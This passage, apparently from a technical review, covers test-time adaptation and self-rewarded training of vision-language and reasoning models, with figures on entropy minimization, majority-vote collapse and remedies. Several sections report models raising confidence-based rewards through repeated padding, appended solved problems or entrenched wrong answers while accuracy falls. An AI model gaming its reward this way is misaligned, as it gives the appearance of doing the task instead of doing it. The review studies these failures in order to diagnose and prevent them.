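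The definition includes both mistakes the model already made and answers that were right before adaptation and became wrong. It also counts a rise in confidence from 60% to 61% the same as one from 60% to 99%. The rates therefore don't show how many errors adaptation introduced or how much more confident the model became.

### Why a diversity term did not help

The diversity term rewards a batch whose average prediction is spread evenly over the classes, which counteracts model collapse. But an unreliable branch can make different mistakes on different images. If those mistakes balance out across the classes, as in the earlier example of wolves and huskies, the average prediction stays even and the diversity term doesn't correct them.

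The fusion module also limits what the term can do, because the module can change how much each branch counts but not either branch's answers. An even spread of classes doesn't indicate which branch deserves more weight on a particular image.

A diversity term did help in Kim and colleagues' experiments, where the predictions were skewed. After Tent, about 25% of CLIP's predictions on CIFAR-10-C fell into a single one of the ten classes. Adding a diversity term and excluding the least confident 5% of each batch from the entropy loss together raised accuracy from 61.9% to 76.9% on CIFAR-10-C and from 25.2% to 33.8% on ImageNet-C. Their method also updates the normalization layers in both encoders, so it can change the features that cause the skew.

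### A gate that limits the less reliable branch

The gate that Chen and colleagues propose estimates which branch to trust before entropy minimization can favour one of them:

1. For each branch, keep a running average of its confident predictions, those with a top probability of at least 70%.
2. Sort the probabilities in a new prediction from largest to smallest, sort the running average in the same way, and add up the differences. A larger total means less trust in the branch.
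3. Measure how much the two branches disagree, both in their probabilities and in how they rank the classes.
4. Set a target weight that favours the more trusted branch, and favour it more strongly if the two disagree.
5. Minimize entropy, with a penalty for moving away from the target weight.

Sorting removes the class names, so a branch that switches from 90% "husky" to 90% "wolf" can keep the same sorted probabilities, and the second step won't detect the change. The trust estimate is also only relative. Of the textual predictions that the method rated more reliable, 73.20% were wrong, compared with 96.77% of those it rated less reliable.

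The gate improved accuracy by 8.5 points with degraded text and by 40.4 points at the strongest level. Its accuracy barely depends on how degraded the text is. With intact images, it scored 66.51% on the first four levels of text degradation and 65.88% on the fifth, while Huang and colleagues report 66.72% for ordinary CLIP on ImageNet. With corrupted images, it scored 26.27% and 26.13%, compared with 26.32% when the text was intact. The gate seems to have almost switched off the textual branch, and the visual branch must have kept usable scores for the classes. A system whose only class descriptions were the degraded prompts might not have usable scores to fall back on.

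The gains were smaller in another test by Chen and colleagues, which used three levels of severity. The gate improved on the unadapted predictions by 0.5 to 2.9 points when the text was degraded and by 1.5 to 3.7 points when both branches were degraded.

Other methods did better than the gate when the images were the main problem. On ImageNet-C with intact text, the gate scored 26.32%, slightly below entropy minimization alone (26.39%) and further below SAR (29.70%) and BATCLIP (30.70%), which adapts CLIP's encoders and the alignment between image and text vectors. Changing the weight between two branches cannot restore information that both encoders have lost, and BATCLIP also led when both branches were degraded, scoring 29.29% against 26.27% for the gate and 25.61% for SAR.

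### Confidence in a model that writes its answers

Unlike CLIP, which chooses from a list of classes, generative image-text models take an image and a question and write an answer. Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, measured whether confidence indicates correctness in one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They used RealWorldQA, a set of 765 multiple-choice questions about photographs of everyday scenes.

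On clean images, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.684, where 0.5 is chance. Under severe Gaussian noise, the AUROC fell to 0.588 (95% confidence interval 0.549 to 0.628), which is still above chance.

The noise turned 168 answers from right to wrong. In all 168 cases, the model ranked a wrong option first, which is true almost by definition because it got these questions wrong. The average margin over the right option, 0.258, is more informative, but Piórczyński and colleagues do not say whether it is a difference in probabilities or in logits. With two options, it would mean about 63% against 37% if measured in probabilities, and 56% against 44% if measured in logits.

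This measurement tests the premise of entropy minimization, not the method itself. Piórczyński and colleagues did not adapt the model to lower its entropy, so adaptation neither caused nor reinforced the 168 wrong answers. A method that simply sharpens each prediction would start from these answers and raise the model's confidence in all of them.

In an ordinary classifier, other images can still correct such a prediction through the shared parameters. Piórczyński and colleagues argue that other examples help much less with multiple-choice questions. "Dog" means the same thing for every photograph, so many images provide evidence about the same boundary. But option A may be "two cars" in one question and "turn left" in the next, so confidence in A on the first doesn't indicate whether A is right on the second. Adaptation could still improve something more general, such as how the model follows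 instructions.

### Lowering the entropy of a generative model

In *InCue*, Wu, Yu and Latecki (2026) ran entropy minimization on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a larger model of the same family. For each question, they took six gradient steps that lowered the entropy over the answer options. They changed only the vectors that represent the image, not the model's weights. They reset the vectors for each question, whereas text-only reasoning models that train on their own confidence carry changes over from one problem to the next.

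On V*, a set of 191 questions about small details in large images, average entropy fell from 0.53 to 0.24. At most two answers changed with any of three step sizes, and accuracy stayed at 61.3%. At least 72 of the model's 74 original mistakes therefore remained. Wu and colleagues do not report entropy separately for right and wrong answers, so it's unclear how much more confident the model became in its mistakes.

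A second benchmark, MME-RealWorld-Lite, gives a better indication. Average entropy fell from 0.74 to 0.39 and accuracy rose from 42.6% to 43.7%, but the average margin between the logit of the right option and that of the strongest wrong one fell by 0.22. Making the model more confident in most of its existing answers would produce this combination, because the margin would grow on questions it gets right and become more negative on the larger number it gets wrong.

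The model received the images in these tests at a reduced resolution that made small details hard to recognize, but with no added noise. The results therefore don't show what entropy minimization would do to the 168 answers that noise reversed.

Wu and colleagues also tried changing which parts of the image the model attends to, instead of how certain it is. Their method, InCue, shifts attention toward parts that the model already attends to and that strongly affect its uncertainty. On the same questions from MME-RealWorld-Lite, InCue raised accuracy by 3.1 points and the average margin of the right option by 0.26, while entropy went from 0.74 to 0.75.

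## Language models trained on their own confidence

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, are usually trained on questions with known answers. The model writes several solutions to each question, a program checks the final answers against the correct one, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. Correct answers are expensive to collect, and for the hardest questions they may not be known. In 2025, several groups instead rewarded models for confidence or for agreement among their answers. Each update carries over to the next question, so mistakes can accumulate.

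### How confidence becomes a reward

Three rewards are common:

| Reward | Formula | A solution scores well if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(p_t) | the model was certain of each next token |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ p_t) | the model gave most alternative tokens very low probability |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one, otherwise 0 | it agrees with the model's other solutions |

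T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the solution, p_t is the model's probability distribution over the next token at step t, and H is its entropy. KL(U ‖ p_t) measures how far p_t is from U, which gives every token the same probability. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the first reward, and *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses the second. *TTRL* (Zuo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the third.

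Entropy and self-certainty behave differently as a model nears certainty. In a choice between two tokens, moving from 90/10 to 99/1 lowers entropy from 0.33 to 0.06, close to its minimum of zero. The same move raises self-certainty, which has no maximum, from 0.51 to 1.61.

All three groups train with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each solution with the others for the same question. It subtracts the average reward of these solutions from each one's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes solutions with a positive result more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose four of eight solutions answer 12, three answer 15 and one answers 20. Under majority vote, the solutions that answer 12 get +1 and the others get −1. If the right answer is 15, training makes all three correct solutions less likely.

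Prabhudesai and colleagues name Tent as the closest earlier method. Like Tent's objective, these rewards contain no information about the true answer, but they work differently in three ways.

Tent minimizes entropy directly, but here the reward only scores a finished text, and training favours texts that score above average. This difference seems to matter, since performance collapsed when Zhao and colleagues optimized self-certainty directly as a loss, while the reward version trained reliably in the same set-up.

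The entropy also measures uncertainty about the next token rather than the final answer, so a model can be confident in every token of a wrong solution. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence near the end of a solution correlated more strongly with correctness than confidence at the start did, but confidence in the answer's own tokens predicted correctness poorly.

A language model writes the text that determines its reward, so it can become more confident by writing something easier to predict. An image classifier doesn't have this option because it cannot change the photograph it receives.

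### The gains of 2025

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained six models with the entropy reward. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, next to two controls: a reward for putting the answer in the right format, and a random reward of 0 or 1.

| Benchmark | Before | Format reward | Random reward | Entropy reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 90.6 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
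| MATH500 (competition problems) | 76.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 82.3 |
| AMC (competition problems) | 42.3 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 51.8 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 11.0 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 27.0 |
| GPQA (graduate science questions) | 31.1 | 33.8 | 34.2 | 36.5 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so a gain of 16 points is about five more correct answers. On every benchmark except GSM8K, the model was trained on the test questions, though without their answers. Some models also improved on GSM8K's separate test questions. For example, Mistral-7B went from 38.1% to 49.2%.

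Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested it on other problems and on programming tasks (LiveCodeBench):

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

Training a model on its own majority-vote answers worked almost as well as training it on correct answers. Using self-certainty as the reward came close in mathematics and did better in programming, perhaps because that reward depends on the whole text and not just the result.

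Part of these gains must come from skills the models already had. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K after training with self-certainty. Before training, it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and training on 7,500 questions without answers is very unlikely to have taught it arithmetic.

Memorized test questions may also have helped. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in such rewards, cites *Reasoning or Memorization?*, which found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model that has memorized an answer will probably be both confident and right, so confidence looks more reliable on that benchmark than it would be on new questions. The same caution applies to the best-known result for majority vote, in which Zuo and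 colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%.

### The sharpening theorem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all these rewards do the same thing: they amplify whatever the model already favours. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Their analysis starts from a standard objective, which maximizes the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from a reference model. This objective has an exact solution:

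new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward/β).

Majority vote gives a reward of 1 or 0. It therefore multiplies the probability of every solution with the majority answer by e^(1/β), and then all probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If the majority answer has total probability p, its new probability is

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Suppose β = 1 and the model gives a wrong answer probability 0.5, the right answer 0.3 and another wrong answer 0.2. The step multiplies the first probability by 2.72, which gives 1.36 and raises the total to 1.86. Dividing by that total gives new probabilities of 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11. The table repeats the step and adds the chance that at least one of eight attempts gives the right answer.

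| Rounds | Favoured wrong answer | Right answer | Other answer | Right at least once in eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 94% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 76% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 45% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 3% |

If the right answer had started with 0.5, two rounds would have raised it to 0.88 and five rounds to 0.993.

The theorem assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training and that every update raises its probability. The proof also requires each update to cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the exact solution. The probability of the majority answer then approaches 1, and the remaining probability shrinks geometrically, by a factor of up to e^(1/β) per round.

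These assumptions contain much of the conclusion, since under them the most common early answer stays the most common. He and colleagues checked them by training on four problems separately, with 1,024 solutions per step. The most common answer never changed, and its share of the solutions rose from 7–15% to more than 98% after 50 steps.

The derivation uses the current model as the reference, so the penalty starts afresh each round. If the reference were always the original model, the example would stop at 0.73. In practice this protection is weak. He et al. tried a penalty with β = 0.005, which delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Even with a fixed reference, a penalty that small allows a factor of e^200.

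The argument is less complete for the other rewards. He et al. sketch a proof for those that rise with a solution's probability and say that self-certainty needs a separate analysis. They also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in its initial answer.

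### Mostly right rewards from mostly wrong labels

Some rewards can be right even when the most common answer, which serves as the label, is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 15, two of eight solutions answer 12, and the other six each give a different wrong answer. The label is then 12, but the other six solutions correctly receive a reward of zero, so 75% of the rewards are right.

Gupta and Joshi cite a run reported by Zuo and colleagues in which, at the start, only 37% of the majority labels were correct but 92% of the rewards were correct. When a question's label is correct, all of its rewards are too, which accounts for 37 of the 92 percentage points. The other 55 come from the 63% of questions with wrong labels, so about 87% of the rewards on those questions were correct. The wrong answers must have been so scattered that few matched the wrong majority label.

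This helps explain why training can work with bad labels, but it makes the rewards look better than they are. In the example with 12 and 15, all eight solutions are wrong, so giving each a reward of zero would be 100% accurate but teach the model nothing. GRPO also gives more weight to the rare positive rewards. The two solutions that answer 12 score +1.73 each and the other six score −0.58 each, so training correctly discourages those six but encourages only the wrong answer 12.

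Reward accuracy then falls as the model sharpens, even if the label never changes. When five of the eight solutions answer 12 and the other three give different wrong answers, 37.5% of the rewards are right. When all eight answer 12, none are. The rewards are then all equal, so this question gives GRPO no training signal, and the model keeps its wrong answer.

### Collapse on large question sets

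He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority vote on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on three competition benchmarks. At first the model did at least as well as a copy trained on correct answers. Then its benchmark accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. According to Gupta and Joshi, reward accuracy in one of these runs fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

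With 64 problems per step, 260 steps is about one pass through the data, so the model trained on each problem roughly once. The loop in the theorem, where a model returns to the same question and reinforces the answer it previously rated most likely, could not occur. The failure must have spread from one question to others through the shared parameters.

The sharpening described by the theorem also does not fully explain the size of the collapse. If every question settled on its initial majority answer, accuracy would end near that of the initial majority vote, which is usually higher than the accuracy of a single attempt. But some models reached a reward accuracy below 1%. This is possible only if nearly every solution either gives a wrong majority answer or gives a correct answer that goes unrewarded. Questions that started with a correct majority answer must therefore have switched to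 a wrong one, which the theorem assumes does not happen.

Tuning did not prevent the collapse. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the size of the updates, the penalty and the number of solutions per question, and even the most stable combination collapsed after around 1,000 steps. Using more solutions brought the collapse forward, to within 220 steps with 16 solutions and within 180 with 32. A larger vote identifies the model's most likely answer more reliably, but this does not help when that answer is wrong.

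Other groups have seen the same pattern. Gupta and Joshi cite *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) for a run in which the share of correct solutions fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose. They also cite a study by Lin and colleagues (2026) in which three models lost 21.6% of the problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while average accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose. The worked example suggests how this can happen, since sharpening raises accuracy on questions where the right answer is already the most likely and removes it on those where the right answer comes second.

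The best evidence that wrong labels cause the collapse comes from *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, May 2026). They compared training three Qwen3 models on mathematics with true answers, with majority labels, and with only the correct majority labels. Training on all the majority labels brought a brief improvement and then rapid deterioration, and the labels were already becoming less accurate before the sharp drop. Training remained stable when the wrong labels were removed.

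The third version still rewarded agreement, so agreement alone does not explain the collapse. Removing the wrong labels requires knowing the answers, so this version can help diagnose the collapse but can't be used on unlabelled questions. Removing them also leaves fewer questions to train on, and smaller updates might add some stability.

### Small question sets are safer

He and colleagues varied the number of different questions but gave every run the same 600 steps of 32 questions each. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 different questions and collapsed with 512 or more. The loop in the theorem had the most opportunity to run on the smallest set, where the model saw each question 600 times. The model reached near-complete agreement on those questions, but its general ability did not suffer.

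They then chose 32 questions on which the majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, still none of the labels matched the true answers, but accuracy on two other benchmarks had improved. This resembles the experiment by Press and colleagues in which Tent improved a classifier using only images it had misclassified.

He et al. suggest that training on a small set of questions changes the model's behaviour only locally. With the small set, the model's output distribution moved about half as far from the original as it did with 512 questions. Better formatting could also explain some of the improvement, since a model can learn to finish its solutions and present its answers properly even when those answers are wrong.

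Stability also varied by model. With the full question set, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept a reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout. Larger size did not prevent instability, since Qwen3-4B became unstable well before the 1.7B version. The step counts may not apply to larger systems because these are all small models, and Gupta and Joshi note that 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model.

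### Wrong answers and degenerate text

A model that scores badly after training on its own confidence may have become sure of wrong answers, or it may have stopped writing usable solutions. Both changes raise the reward, but through different parts of the formulas.

Token entropy is averaged over the text, so predictable padding lowers it. If a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5, adding 300 tokens of repeated text with almost no entropy brings the average down to about 0.125, whatever the answer is. In the experiments by He and colleagues, training with either of the two entropy rewards ended in repetition.

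Another reward, the probability of the whole text, has the opposite flaw. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a text of 10 tokens has a probability of 35% and one of 100 tokens has 0.003%. Models trained on this reward wrote shorter and shorter answers.

When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to compute self-certainty, they saw a more elaborate form of padding. Around step 100, the model being trained began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score while accuracy collapsed. Using the current model as the scorer prevented this in their test, but Gupta and Joshi point to longer runs in which self-certainty also collapsed.

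Majority vote rewards only the final answer, so padding a solution does not increase the reward. Its failures are closer to entrenched errors, with solutions that remain readable but agree on a wrong answer. The text can still deteriorate, however. *SPINE* (Wu, George and colleagues, 2025) describes majority-vote training in which solutions became shorter and agreement rose while accuracy fell, until the model settled on a few short answers that were often wrong. A model that gave the same answer to every question would receive the maximum reward, much as a collapsed classifier has zero entropy.

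Dividing by length can reduce the bias toward short texts, and a penalty can discourage repetition, but neither helps with a well-written solution that ends in the wrong number.

### Buying a few labels

Correcting such a solution takes information from outside the model. One option is to pay for some true answers, and Wang and colleagues ask which questions are worth the money. For each question, they compute the GRPO scores of its solutions twice, once with the true answer and once with the majority label, and take the distance between the two lists:

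gap = ‖A_true − A_majority‖.

In the first example, four solutions answer 12, three answer 15 and one answers 20. The gap is 5.3 if the right answer is 15, and 2.8 if no solution is right. If none is right, all eight solutions get a reward of zero, so using the true answer only cancels a bad update. When some solutions are right, using the true answer also reinforces them.

Correcting the labels with the largest gaps prevented collapse, while choosing questions at random within the same budget did not. This comparison used the true answers to find the gaps. For practical use, Wang and colleagues train two small classifiers on the true answers obtained so far. The first estimates whether a majority label is correct, and the second predicts the gap for questions with doubtful labels. The system obtains true answers for the questions with the largest predicted gaps, discards the other doubtful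 questions, and keeps the majority labels for the rest. With true answers for 20% of the questions, it consistently outperformed plain majority-vote training and came much closer to the results of training with all the true answers.

### Outside checkers

A checker can replace some of the labels if checking a solution is easier than finding one. *JURY-RL* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi also survey, accepts a majority answer only if a computer can verify a proof of it in the formal language Lean. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on true answers.

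Lean checks the proof, but not whether the formal statement matches the original question. The pipeline translates each answer into Lean automatically, and its precision was 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong.

Even a poor checker can be useful if it only changes how much each vote counts. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave extra weight to solutions that passed a tool-based check. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the solutions that passed were correct, but the weighted vote beat the plain one in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every solution that failed the check made results worse. Wrong solutions that pass may do little harm if they are spread over many different answers.

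He and colleagues tested a model that checks its own answers on the Countdown puzzle, which involves combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Finding the expression is hard, but checking it takes only simple arithmetic. Reward accuracy dipped around step 200 and then recovered, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both. This kind of self-checking adds information only to the extent that the model is better at checking than at solving.

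Many outside checks are reliable in only one direction. A program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may also be wrong. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found that between 20% and 67% of the programs that passed the public tests were still incorrect. Their method makes rejected solutions less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones. It skips any question where every solution fails, because nothing then indicates which solutions should become more likely instead.

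In the worked example, dividing the wrong answer's probability by e instead of multiplying it would lower that probability from 0.5 to 0.27 and raise the right answer's from 0.3 to 0.44, making the right answer the most likely. The table shows how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct, averaged over five benchmarks in programming, logic and mathematics.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
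| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.9 | 44.9 |
| Entropy reward | 47.2 | 44.9 |
| Reward for passing the checks | 48.9 | 48.3 |
| Learning from failures only | 52.9 | 52.1 |

The entropy reward added almost nothing by this measure, as one would expect from a method that concentrates on answers the model already favours.

Some methods stabilize training without any outside information. Wu and colleagues update only the tokens where the model is undecided about how to continue, and keep their entropy within a set range so that alternatives do not disappear too early. With this method, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 58.0% over five benchmarks, compared with 52.9% with plain majority vote. But the labels still come from the vote, so if most of the model's solutions share the same mistake, the method rewards it.
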